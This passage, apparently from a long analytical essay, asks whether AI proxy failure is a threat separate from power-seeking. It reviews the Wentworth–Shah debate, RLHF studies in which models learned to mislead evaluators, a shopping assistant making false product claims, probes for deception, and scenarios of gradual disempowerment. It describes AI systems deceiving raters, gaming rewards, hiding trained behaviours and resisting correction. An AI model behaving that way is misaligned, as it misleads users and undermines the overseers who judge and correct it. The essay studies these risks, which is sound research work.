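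As with short-term incentives, Mauricio sees no reason why ambiguity would get much worse unless AI systems seek power. But ambiguity could get much worse without power-seeking, because the systems are improving the same figures that people use to judge them. As the systems become more capable, the figures look better, even if the things they are supposed to measure do not improve. The evidence for a fault could therefore get weaker as the fault gets worse, without any system trying to hide it.

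Clarke adds that AI could produce a great deal of misinformation. Even if it convinced no one, this misinformation could prevent collective action by dividing the attention of people trying to understand the problem.

On the other hand, AI could make society easier to understand. Ngo argued that central planners today know very little about many important parts of the economy, and that automation would let people track far more of them. He thought people would have to be extraordinarily confused not to notice a disaster. This is convincing for disasters such as famine, but in Christiano's first story people lose influence in a way that does not look like a disaster while it is happening.

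CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime and police activity, is one case where people discovered that a measure was bad. It affects officers' pay and promotion. According to Clarke, who relied on a podcast for these claims, it made cities much safer at first, but officers then began to under-report crimes and to target people who resembled known offenders in race and age. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. People eventually found out about the tampering, partly because outsiders could ask officers what they were doing.

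Clarke worried that it might be harder to catch AI systems interfering with a measurement. Shah disagreed because he considered machine learning systems much easier to interpret than humans. He did not expect institutions to become harder to understand if AI systems replaced people one at a time. A single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution had been, but he thought people would have lost their chance to prevent the failure well before then.

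Another commenter, Ofer, argued that replacing even one person with an AI system could make decisions harder to understand. It is easier to find out why a newspaper editor ran a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post, because the editor can answer questions. Ofer also suggested that an AI system advising a company's chief executive might interact with one advising its regulator in ways nobody could follow. Shah thought this possible but unlikely, because he expected developers to train AI systems to communicate in ordinary language.

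The effect of pace is also uncertain. Clarke suggests that people might have acted sooner on climate change if its effects had appeared faster. But if AI changes the world too quickly, the first clear warning may come too late. Clarke leans towards thinking faster change is worse, because institutions move slowly even when people want them to act.

Mauricio's second premise is therefore plausible only for faults that people can recognise. He seems to accept this, since he is untroubled by dependence on AI only as long as people can still find and repair its faults. The question is whether people could lose that ability even if no AI system tried to take it away.

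### Dependency and loss of skills

People may come to rely on AI so heavily that they cannot stop using it. Clarke imagines a study showing that electricity will eventually make humanity's future worse. People would look for ways to modify the electricity network and try to refute the study, but they probably wouldn't give up electricity. Giving it up would badly destabilise society, increasing the chance of war and making other existential risks harder to deal with.

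Mauricio replies that this explains why AI might become permanent, but not why *misaligned* AI would. Society could keep using AI and fix what is wrong with it. Clarke's example supports Mauricio, because modifying the electricity network would solve the problem without anyone giving up electricity.

The reply works less well against the other half of Clarke's mechanism, which concerns skills. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors, lawyers and businesspeople, society would probably save money by closing most of the schools that train people for those jobs. Clarke also notes that the agricultural and industrial revolutions still needed people at most stages of production, while in the first story the economy could run without most people.

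Suppose AI systems run every hospital and pursue high survival rates and good patient ratings. To notice that these figures no longer reflect good care, people would need another way to judge care. If hardly any human doctors are left, they might have to ask a different AI system, which could have learned medicine from the same figures. People would also need better systems to replace the old ones. Clarke assumes that researchers still don't know how to build AI that pursues hard-to-measure goals, so the replacements might well have the same fault.

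This is a reason the chance of correction could fall over time even if no AI system seeks power. It isn't conclusive, because people can preserve skills they consider important and relearn skills they have lost. A society that noticed it was losing its doctors could pay to train more. But it would have to value doctors' judgement even while the AI systems scored better on every available measure.

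Of the five mechanisms, Shah thought that dependency and opposition by the AI systems were the main reasons to expect lock-in. Clarke relies even more on opposition. After describing the other four mechanisms, Clarke asks whether people would not eventually realise that something had gone wrong and make a proper attempt to fix it, even if this meant a difficult period of relearning old skills. Clarke answers that the AI systems might oppose the attempt. This is close to Mauricio's position, at least if opposition always involves power-seeking.

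### What YouTube's changes show

To illustrate lock-in, Nanda asked readers to imagine how hard it would be to ban social media. Mauricio thought improving social media was a better comparison, and that did not seem so hard to him. His example was YouTube, which at first had its recommendation algorithm maximise clicks and later changed it to learn from human feedback.

YouTube's own account broadly supports him. In an archived explanation, YouTube says it learned in 2011 that people who click on a video do not necessarily watch it, and added watch time as a signal in 2012. According to a spokeswoman cited by Fortune (2019), the company changed the system again in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

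The surveys ask people to rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube counts the time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five. Since most viewing does not lead to a survey response, the company trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Viewers can also object more directly with the "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" buttons, which YouTube's help pages list among the signals the system uses.

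The company now describes its aims much more broadly. YouTube says its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Beaupré, a YouTube director, said that no metric by itself is a good indicator of value. He gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching a video in the hope of a payoff that never comes, which adds to watch time but leaves the viewer disappointed.

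So people found faults in a widely used proxy and replaced it more than once, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the software hindered them. This is evidence for Mauricio's second premise.

But each replacement was another proxy. Predicted survey answers are closer than clicks to what viewers want, but they still measure only what viewers would report. Clarke cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that algorithms designed to maximise clicks make people's views more extreme, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. If a recommender did change someone's tastes in this way, that person might give the resulting videos five stars, and a satisfaction survey would then miss the problem or even hide it.

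YouTube also had a commercial reason to fix the faults it found. A company that sells advertising gains little from clicks on videos that nobody watches. It has less reason to fix harm to people who do not use the site, or harm from videos that its viewers enjoy. Fortune reported in 2019, seven years after YouTube began using watch time, that YouTube's executives had only recently started to discuss rewarding videos according to "a rubric for responsibility".

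These accounts come mostly from the company and describe what it measures, so they do not establish that viewers are better off. A recommender from the 2010s was also much easier to replace than a system that runs a large part of the economy would be. The example shows that people can change a proxy that is causing obvious problems, but it gives much less reason to expect a series of such changes to lead to what people really want.

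### Opposition by the AI systems

Mauricio dismisses the last mechanism in one line, arguing that AI systems that oppose human attempts to regain influence are clearly seeking power. But Clarke describes two forms of opposition, and the objection is much stronger against one than the other.

In the more obvious form, AI systems resist being switched off or given new objectives because either would lower their scores. General-purpose systems might divide people's attention among different issues to keep them from acting together. They might also cut funding for research on AI with goals that are hard to measure, or undermine the leaders of the opposition. All of this is power-seeking as a means to a higher score, so Mauricio is right to count it as a sub-case.

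In the other form, which continues the problem of ambiguity, AI systems do their jobs so well by the available measures that people become less and less likely to notice a fault. Clarke expects such systems eventually to manipulate people's values and how they perceive the world, perhaps through highly addictive games or persuasive media. Some of this could be power-seeking, if a system planned to make people less able to correct it. But a game that becomes more addictive because it is optimized for playing time could have the same effect without any such plan.

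Clarke's most useful example is a narrow system with a short horizon, an AI police service that has limited resources and tries to minimise the number of complaints it receives before the end of the day. An advertising campaign to persuade the public that complaining is pointless would take too long to help it, but it might still offer people better protection if they do not file complaints.

People find out that a police service is failing partly through complaints. If the city runs the same system every day, the number of complaints could stay low for years, even though the system never plans beyond the end of the day and gains nothing from avoiding correction. Here, pursuing a proxy makes correction harder without any power-seeking.

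The problem need not be permanent. The city could hire someone to interview residents, and the police system would have no reason to interfere. A power-seeking system would try to influence the interviewer or prevent the interviews. People can keep looking for a way around an obstacle that does not respond to them, but a power-seeking system keeps creating new obstacles. This difference is probably the best reason to accept Mauricio's third premise.

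However, an obstacle can also adapt through the choices people make. If the city keeps changing its police software until the interviews look good too, it may defeat the new check by ending up with a system that happens to satisfy interviewers without improving safety.

Carlsmith pointed out that people also have reasons to build systems with longer horizons. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on Clarke's post, expected competition to push people towards such systems. She expected the systems to benefit whoever deployed them at first, but eventually to destroy everything humans value. If she is right, narrow systems like the police service may not stay typical for long, and more catastrophes that begin with proxies will involve power-seeking. That would support Mauricio's view of what is likely, but it would not show that power-seeking is necessary.

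### Three historical precedents

Clarke also looked for cases in which the same mechanisms had caused lasting harm or loss of influence.

| Precedent | Mechanisms involved | What made the change hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Short-term incentives, regulatory capture, ambiguity | Physical changes to the climate |
| The agricultural revolution | Short-term incentives, dependency | Populations too large to live by foraging, and the loss of foraging skills |
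| The colonisation of New Zealand | Short-term incentives, ambiguity, opposition | Manipulation, confiscation of land and war |

Electricity companies that stopped burning fossil fuels would have lost business to others that continued. Scientists did not reach a consensus that human emissions were contributing to climate change until the 1990s, and Clarke reports that five oil companies had spent €251 million since 2010 on lobbying to weaken the European Union's climate laws. These obstacles do not prevent people from acting eventually, but some of the damage is irreversible. Mauricio's argument does not fully deal with the possibility that a temporary obstacle might keep people from correcting a bad proxy until after it had done permanent harm.

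Agriculture arguably made life worse on average for thousands of years. Denser populations suffered more epidemics, farm work put more strain on the body, and a less varied diet may have caused malnutrition, although researchers disagree about how to interpret ancient remains. Farming communities nevertheless grew larger than neighbouring groups of foragers and displaced them. After a few generations, the farmers could not have fed themselves by hunting and gathering. People have since reduced many of these harms without giving up farming, which fits Mauricio's distinction between abandoning a technology and fixing it. But the improvement took thousands of years and came too late for the displaced foragers.

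New Zealand is the closest analogy to Christiano's first story. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there. They generally welcomed early contact with the British, and trade at first made them better off. Each tribe had good reason to trade for guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers.

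The trades that benefited each tribe weakened the Māori as a whole. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of New Zealand for the equivalent of about 225,000 New Zealand dollars today. More land allowed more settlers to come and dominate the farming economy. Once the British were established, their interests diverged from those of the Māori. They broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more of it under a law passed in 1863, and fought the Māori in the New Zealand Wars. By 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future, and Clarke says that Māori values have had only a fairly weak influence on it since.

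Shah found the Māori case very similar to how he would expect the first story to happen. The case also supports Mauricio's argument more than the idea of a separate threat, because although trade and uncertainty put the Māori in a weak position, the British then used manipulation and force to keep and extend their control. AI systems that did the same would be seeking power.

Clarke regards these precedents as far from decisive and suggests that future work look for cases where the same mechanisms did not cause lock-in. Such cases would make a large difference, because three examples chosen because the outcome lasted cannot show how often societies faced the same pressures and recovered.

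### How bad a permanent outcome has to be

Mauricio's first premise requires a permanent outcome, but a permanent outcome is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Clarke describes four possibilities:

- The world is much worse than today. Humans become far weaker than AI systems and slowly die out, as many insects are doing now.
- The world is worse than today. AI has cured disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities.
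- The world is better than today. Human values still have some influence, but people can use only 1% of the "cosmic endowment", meaning the resources in space that humanity could otherwise have used.
- The world is much better than today. People lead fairly good lives with the help of AI systems whose proxies capture much of what matters, because people corrected them along the way. Humanity still does not use the whole cosmic endowment.

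Clarke thinks Christiano had the third in mind but doesn't see why it should be the most likely. It could still be an existential catastrophe, because the definition includes the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. If the value of the future is proportional to the resources people use, losing 99% of those resources would mean losing 99% of that value. Someone who cares more about how well people live than about how many there are might not see this as a catastrophe.

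Such a long view has two opposite effects on Mauricio's argument. It makes proxy failure more serious, since even a pleasant world can fall far short of what was possible. But it also makes lock-in harder, because the outcome has to last for as long as humanity could otherwise have used those resources. A misleading measure that lasted 500 years would do great harm, but if people corrected it then, humanity might still have almost all of its future ahead of it.

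A mediocre world might also be unstable. Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, argued that almost any easily measured goal leads to a world without humans if a system optimises for it hard enough. For example, an AI system with the goal of preventing cancer could kill everyone who might get it. He allowed that people might survive for decades before this happened. His argument makes the first story more dangerous, but it assumes AI systems that can take any resources, so the threat he describes is close to power-seeking.

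In mild cases, pursuing a bad measure does harm that falls far short of an existential catastrophe. Clarke mentions the pressure on academics to publish papers, which damages research in some ways. But universities still produce a great deal of important work, and it is not obvious that another system would be better.

The commenter who supported Mauricio under Nanda's post considered milder proxy failure a missed opportunity, but thought it might still be more valuable to work on than education, given how important AI could be. Nanda expected AI to make the harmful pursuit of metrics significantly worse, but found it "highly unclear" whether this would lead to an existential catastrophe, a permanent but mediocre set of values, or short-term damage that people would repair.

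A missed opportunity can also make other disasters more likely. Clarke imagines an algorithm that gives health advice during a pandemic to minimise short-term deaths. It might recommend a complete lockdown, even if the effects on mental health and the economy would cause more deaths later. Such an error could leave a society less able to cope with an existential catastrophe, though it would not be one itself.

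## The argument that disaster needs fewer assumptions

Mauricio asked how a bad proxy could do permanent damage if no AI system sought power. In a 2022 comment on DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth instead asked why anyone would add a power-seeking schemer to a story that already seemed to end in disaster without one. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the post, replied on his own behalf.

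### Wentworth's case

In the DeepMind team's consensus model, a system plans to gain power and deceives people to get it. Wentworth thought Christiano's first story was more likely to happen by default. His comments amount to the following argument.

1. Training with human feedback already rewards misleading people, because raters reward what looks good to them.
2. Companies will use AI to run many large systems, and to change the world faster than people can react, because this is profitable.
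3. Those two conditions are enough to set off the first story.
4. The power-seeking story needs more. The system must reason about consequences, conclude that power would help it, and have a stronger reason to deceive people than whatever reasons it has not to.
5. The first story therefore deserves more probability.

Wentworth objected that the power-seeking story included assumptions a disaster did not need. He did not think the story was implausible. He expected advanced AI to end up reasoning about consequences anyway, and before developers built such a system, he wanted them to be very sure it would not seek power.

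Wentworth added the second step when another commenter asked whether deception alone could cause an existential catastrophe. The commenter wrote that a language model that wanted to deceive everyone it talked to would deceive a number of people, but seemed to pose no further danger unless it was also trying to take over. Wentworth answered that the danger comes from what people will have put AI in charge of. The commenter accepted that specification gaming alone could cause an existential catastrophe under the wrong social conditions.

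### Shah's reply

Shah began with a system that people can still switch off. If it never considers deceiving them, it will choose plans that openly ask for their help with things they do not want, and they will stop it. Suppose its plan requires a city's electricity for its own computers. It would request the electricity, and the city would refuse. Shah argued that a catastrophe requires deception as long as people have this kind of control.

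Shah expected systems to start thinking about deception at a much lower level of capability than they would need to ignore people altogether. Even a system with no off switch would probably have to think about people, since they might build a rival AI.

He guessed the odds were about 20 to 1 that an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI would involve explicit deception. He also thought this detail made the story more useful because it suggests a remedy. A system that explicitly deceives people "knows" it is doing something its designers did not intend, so researchers could look for ways to extract that knowledge, which may be easier than specifying everything humans value.

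Wentworth suspected that he and Shah disagreed about how capable an AI must be to disempower humanity. He thought it might be enough for the AI to surpass a very intelligent person by as much as that person surpasses someone well below average, provided copies were cheap. To illustrate the gap, he compared someone who organises a small campus protest against a law with someone who finds the official responsible for it and makes the case directly. Shah roughly agreed about the capability but did not see why it mattered here. Wentworth's illustration partly supports Shah, because the second person succeeds by understanding how other people will respond, and a system with that skill would probably also notice when deceiving them would help.

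### Deceptive habits

They also disagreed about what "explicit" means. Wentworth pointed out that people often mislead others by first deceiving themselves, or behave better, without thinking about it, when someone is watching. He expected training with human feedback to produce similar habits in AI. Training a system against tools that detect deception would make this worse, since it would favour whatever deception the tools missed. He would not necessarily expect such a system to contain any thought about deceiving people.

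Shah found this plausible, though he did not see exactly how it would lead to disaster. He proposed a broader definition, under which the system at some point computes a reason why the deceptive action is better and acts on it. Wentworth replied that intelligent systems save effort by never considering most of the alternatives. For example, a sales assistant might work out the honest answer, predict that giving it would lose the sale, and give a false one instead. Shah's definition clearly covers this assistant, but it may not cover one that has learned to praise every product and never considers the honest answer.

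They agreed this was not central to their disagreement. Shah still thought researchers could reasonably hope to notice the problem by analysing the system and extracting its knowledge. Wentworth accepted that detection was possible in principle, but said researchers would need to look for something more general than thoughts about deception. He did not think any current work of this kind was on track to detect either one.

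### When fewer assumptions make a story more likely

Shah joked that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens". It is at least as probable as any more detailed story of doom, but it gives nobody anything to work on.

Adding a condition to a story can never make it more probable, but this supports Wentworth's argument only if the shorter story still ends in catastrophe. "AI runs most of the economy and tends to mislead people" is more probable than the same statement with a takeover added, but it describes a situation that people might recover from.

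Leaving out an assumption is also different from assuming it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that Wentworth's first two conditions hold, and that AI systems explicitly deceive people in half of those cases.

| Case | Probability | Chance of catastrophe in this case | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions hold, with explicit deception | 30% | 20% | 6% |
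| Conditions hold, without explicit deception | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |

The story that leaves deception open has a probability of 6.3%, compared with 6% for the story that includes it, so Wentworth's rule holds. But catastrophes with explicit deception are 20 times as likely as those without it, as Shah guessed. To show that explicit deception is unimportant, Wentworth would have to argue that the 1% in the table should be much closer to the 20%. He would need a reason to think people could not recover even from systems that mislead them only by habit. In his comments, he describes how such a situation would begin in more detail than how it would become permanent.

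Shah's argument also depends on an assumption, which is that when a system reveals harmful plans, people will recognise the harm and be able to stop it. That is reasonable for a system that asks for a city's electricity, but less so for one whose stated plan is to raise customer ratings, since its owners asked for that and may not see the harm.

### What odds of 20 to 1 imply

Odds of 20 to 1 mean that about 95% of misalignment catastrophes (20 out of every 21) would involve explicit deception. The odds do not measure how likely a catastrophe is. If the total risk were 10%, catastrophes without explicit deception would account for about 0.5 percentage points of it.

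Solving explicit deception might not reduce the risk all the way from 10% to 0.5%, because some of the futures that avoided a catastrophe involving explicit deception might later have one without it. Similarly, some people saved from heart disease later die of cancer. If a fifth of the rescued futures had the second kind of catastrophe, the remaining risk would be about 2.4%, so solving explicit deception would have removed about 76% of the risk instead of 95%.

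Shah anticipated this objection. He thought a catastrophe without explicit deception was unlikely even assuming that none involving explicit deception had occurred, and said this was the main point on which someone could change his mind. The probability under that assumption is therefore more useful than the 5% for deciding how much to worry about proxies once explicit deception is solved.

The remaining risk could be higher than Shah thought, because Wentworth's two conditions would still hold in many of the futures saved by teaching AI systems not to lie. That teaching does not reduce how much of the economy the systems run or fix what their training rewards. The risk could also be lower, because a method that reveals what a system knows might show that customers are worse off than their ratings suggest, even if the system never tried to hide it.

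### Deception is not the same as power-seeking

Wentworth and Shah argued over deception, but a system can deceive people without seeking power, or seek power openly.

| | Seeks power | Does not seek power |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicitly deceives people** | Hides its aims so that nobody will switch it off | Reports that a failed repair worked, because the report earns a better score |
| **Does not explicitly deceive people** | Openly buys up competitors to raise future profit | Recommends whatever people watch longest |

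Shah's 95% covers the whole top row, which includes catastrophes with explicit deception but no power-seeking. For example, repair systems across the economy could keep giving false reports until essential services collapsed for good, without any system trying to gain or keep control. Neither the 95% nor the 5% is an estimate of how often catastrophe involves power-seeking, so someone who accepts his odds could still think that proxies are a separate threat from it.

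Most of Shah's reasoning is about systems with large aims of their own that people would want to stop, so he probably had the top left cell mainly in mind. His odds would support Mauricio more directly if they applied only to that cell, but he did not give a figure for it.

### Market selection as a source of power-seeking

Wentworth thought the explanation with the fewest assumptions was economic, though he did not rule out power-seeking. If companies use many AI systems to make money, systems that deceive people in ways that gain power will tend to make more profit, whether or not the deception is intentional. Markets will then favour those systems, as they already favour profitable companies.

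Suppose 1% of the money invested in AI systems goes to ones that happen to make customers dependent on them. Owners reinvest the profits, and in each round the money in these systems grows by 20% relative to the money in the rest. After 25 rounds they have about half of the total, and after 50 rounds about 99%. This can happen without any system planning it or any owner wanting dependent customers.

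Mauricio could treat this version of the first story as a sub-case of power-seeking only by counting selection as power-seeking. Carlsmith's definition does not count selection, so under that definition the story remains a separate threat.

Shah's remedy works best if some system has information about what is happening, but someone might have to compare many companies over several years to see market selection.

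Selection does not always favour deception, though. Companies caught cheating lose customers, and courts can fine them. The 20% advantage in the example would become a disadvantage if people could reliably recognise the harm and punish it. Markets reward misleading systems only while the deception goes unnoticed or costs less than it earns, so Wentworth's argument still depends on how well people can judge what AI systems do.

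### Does human feedback teach models to mislead people?

When Wentworth wrote, he treated it as established that training with human feedback selects for deception. The best-known attempt to test this with real evaluators came two years later. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after such training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

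In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The reward came from a network trained either on human judgements from the same kind of task or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The other task was programming, where the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

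Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They did not know which model had produced each answer or program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
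|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

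Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training cut off most of each passage. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The network that supplied the reward was not given the passage. The model often couldn't find the right answer, and the reward network couldn't identify it, so sounding persuasive was almost the only way for the model to increase its reward.

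Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general preferences, using a newer model, the full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They found no sign of reward hacking.

Their attempt to isolate the cause was less conclusive. When they withheld the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but reward hacking did not return, so something other than the missing text must have contributed to the original result. They also defined reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, which would miss a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the shortening affected only about a third of the problems, and they would be somewhat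 surprised if it explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They wrote that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward network imitates people who lack the time to check a long source. The second point is relevant to Christiano's story, where people increasingly cannot check what AI systems tell them. But it doesn't explain why the model itself should lack the passage. A capable system would often know the right answer, and giving that answer might be the easiest way to convince a rater.

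A separate experiment avoids that problem by controlling the information the model has. In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an AI shopping assistant helped customers who could see only the prices of three products. The assistant's private information confirmed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, ruled it out, or left it open. The researchers compared small models before and after they were trained to satisfy users immediately.

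When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, one of the models still claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, false claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. A second language model classified the claims, so the exact figures depend partly on its judgement.

This is good evidence for Wentworth's first premise in cases where people give feedback before they can discover the truth. *RLHS (2025)* distinguishes this problem, in which people mispredict how a decision will turn out, from cases where a system gains by withholding information to avoid a bad rating. A false claim should be less likely to win good feedback once customers have used the product.

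Other results are mixed. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared models trained to follow instructions with the same models before that training. The trained models were up to 70% less deceptive in a conversation about nutrition and up to 24% less deceptive in one about charity. But they were often more deceptive in negotiations and in a housing task, where deception could help them succeed.

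*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied a different behaviour, in which a model appears to comply with a dangerous request but gives a deliberately useless answer. Six publicly available models showed no significant difference in this behaviour between versions trained on examples and versions trained on human preferences. This counts against the idea that preference training makes every kind of dishonesty more common, though six models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

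Wentworth's premise is therefore too broad as he stated it. Training on approval can teach models to mislead people, especially when people like a false answer and cannot check it. When people can check, or when the truth earns approval more easily than a falsehood, the same kind of training can make models more accurate. Chandna and colleagues doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how large the effect is in ordinary training with paid raters, but they accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

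### Can researchers extract what a system knows?

The same experiments bear on Shah's remedy. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write faulty programs, and a similar probe identified those programs with a score of 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the model that had learned from human feedback to mislead people.

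That failure fits Wentworth's expectation that a model may have deceptive habits without any recognisable thought of deceiving anyone. But a weak programming model may not know that its program is wrong, in which case a probe would have no hidden knowledge to find.

Liang and colleagues' result is more encouraging for Shah. They estimated the shopping assistant's beliefs by asking it questions directly and measuring the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Training changed what it told customers much more than it changed these estimates, so the model still had the information, but its statements reflected it less. A method that extracted the information could have warned the customers, even if the assistant had learned to reassure them without computing any reason to deceive.

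Researchers have also practised on models deliberately trained to hide a behaviour. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of one such model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Developers had trained the original to exploit flaws in reward networks and conceal this, and four teams had investigated it earlier that year. Such exercises let researchers test methods against a known answer, but the probe's failure suggests that methods that find a deliberately trained behaviour may miss one that nobody intended to create.

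## Losing control when no AI system seeks it

A method that revealed everything one AI system knew might still miss a danger that came from how thousands of systems and companies interact. Several researchers have described futures in which humanity dies or loses power without any single AI system trying to take control. These scenarios are the most serious challenge to Mauricio's claim, provided they actually begin with a bad proxy and involve no power-seeking.

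### The Production Web

Critch tells several versions of his story about competing automated companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors share the world and none dominates it. The first version goes like this:

1. Technology companies sell software that analyses a firm's cash flows, work and internal relationships, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their jobs.
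2. Firms that automate slowly fall behind, so nearly every industry automates.
3. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with one another and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without any outside company.
4. One firm develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
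5. Human-run banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail they need for audits.
6. Goods become very cheap. Competition law asks whether consumers are better off, so it is hard or impossible to make a legal case against the firms. Even their boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only appeasing them.
7. People finally agree that the firms' objectives threaten human survival. By then the firms' facilities are everywhere, well defended and essential to meeting basic needs.
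8. The firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Humanity dies out.

Critch then describes variants of the story that end the same way. In one, engineers automate their work before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax theirs too or lose importance. Shutting the firms down would mean a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them.

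Critch uses the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for one that reaches the same end whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. It corrects deviations because any firm or country that slows down loses ground to the rest.

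The process may be less robust than he suggests. A reviewer who admired the post doubted its assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automated ones.

The story also involves power-seeking. In its fastest version, automated organisations release news selectively to make companies more willing to deal with them, and give out cars and yachts to discourage homeowners from supporting regulation. They also send lethal drones to encourage some national leaders to give up nuclear weapons. Even in the slow version, something has to defend the facilities. No single system takes over the world, but many appear to seek power as a means to production, and Mauricio could easily count that as a sub-case of power-seeking.

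### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, try to explain how humanity could lose control without any coordinated bid for power by AI. They argue that society serves people partly because people steer it on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because it can't run without them. Society's dependence on people is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

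Someone who wants a coffee can buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas supply it for wages, and because the customer has wages to spend. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product, and about 60% of it goes to pay for labour. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left others for people to do. If AI does nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, people lose their wages and most of their influence as customers. This could begin before AI can do the work, since people don't want to spend years learning a skill that will soon be worthless.

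States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers has to worry they might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue. Their rulers depend less on citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Profits from AI could put every government in that position, and automating the police would remove the risk of officers refusing orders.

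Rentier states are the closest thing to a real test of this argument, but they don't all support it. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a new source of income. But oil did not replace Norway's workers, officials or police.

Ideas, customs and art have always needed people to carry them, so an idea that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. AI systems that write, recommend and consume much of culture could keep such an idea going without people. A small, mostly harmless case began in 2023, when a volatile personality calling itself Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

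Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less say. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run activities outbid them.

### How one loss leads to another

Even a healthy state can weaken its citizens' political position when it tries to repair a damaged economy. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can still buy what they need, but the government no longer depends on their taxes, and it can now threaten to stop their payments. Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem with a state that regulates AI-made media to protect culture, because the state gains influence over what voters believe.

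The economy also affects the state. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and looser laws bring them more profit. Humanity could lose control this way even if nobody wanted it to and every AI system followed its instructions throughout. A company opposes a rule that would cost it money, a government builds AI because its rival is building it, and someone defends their relationship with a chatbot.

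Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and measuring how much influence people still have. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more reason companies have to evade it. They think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

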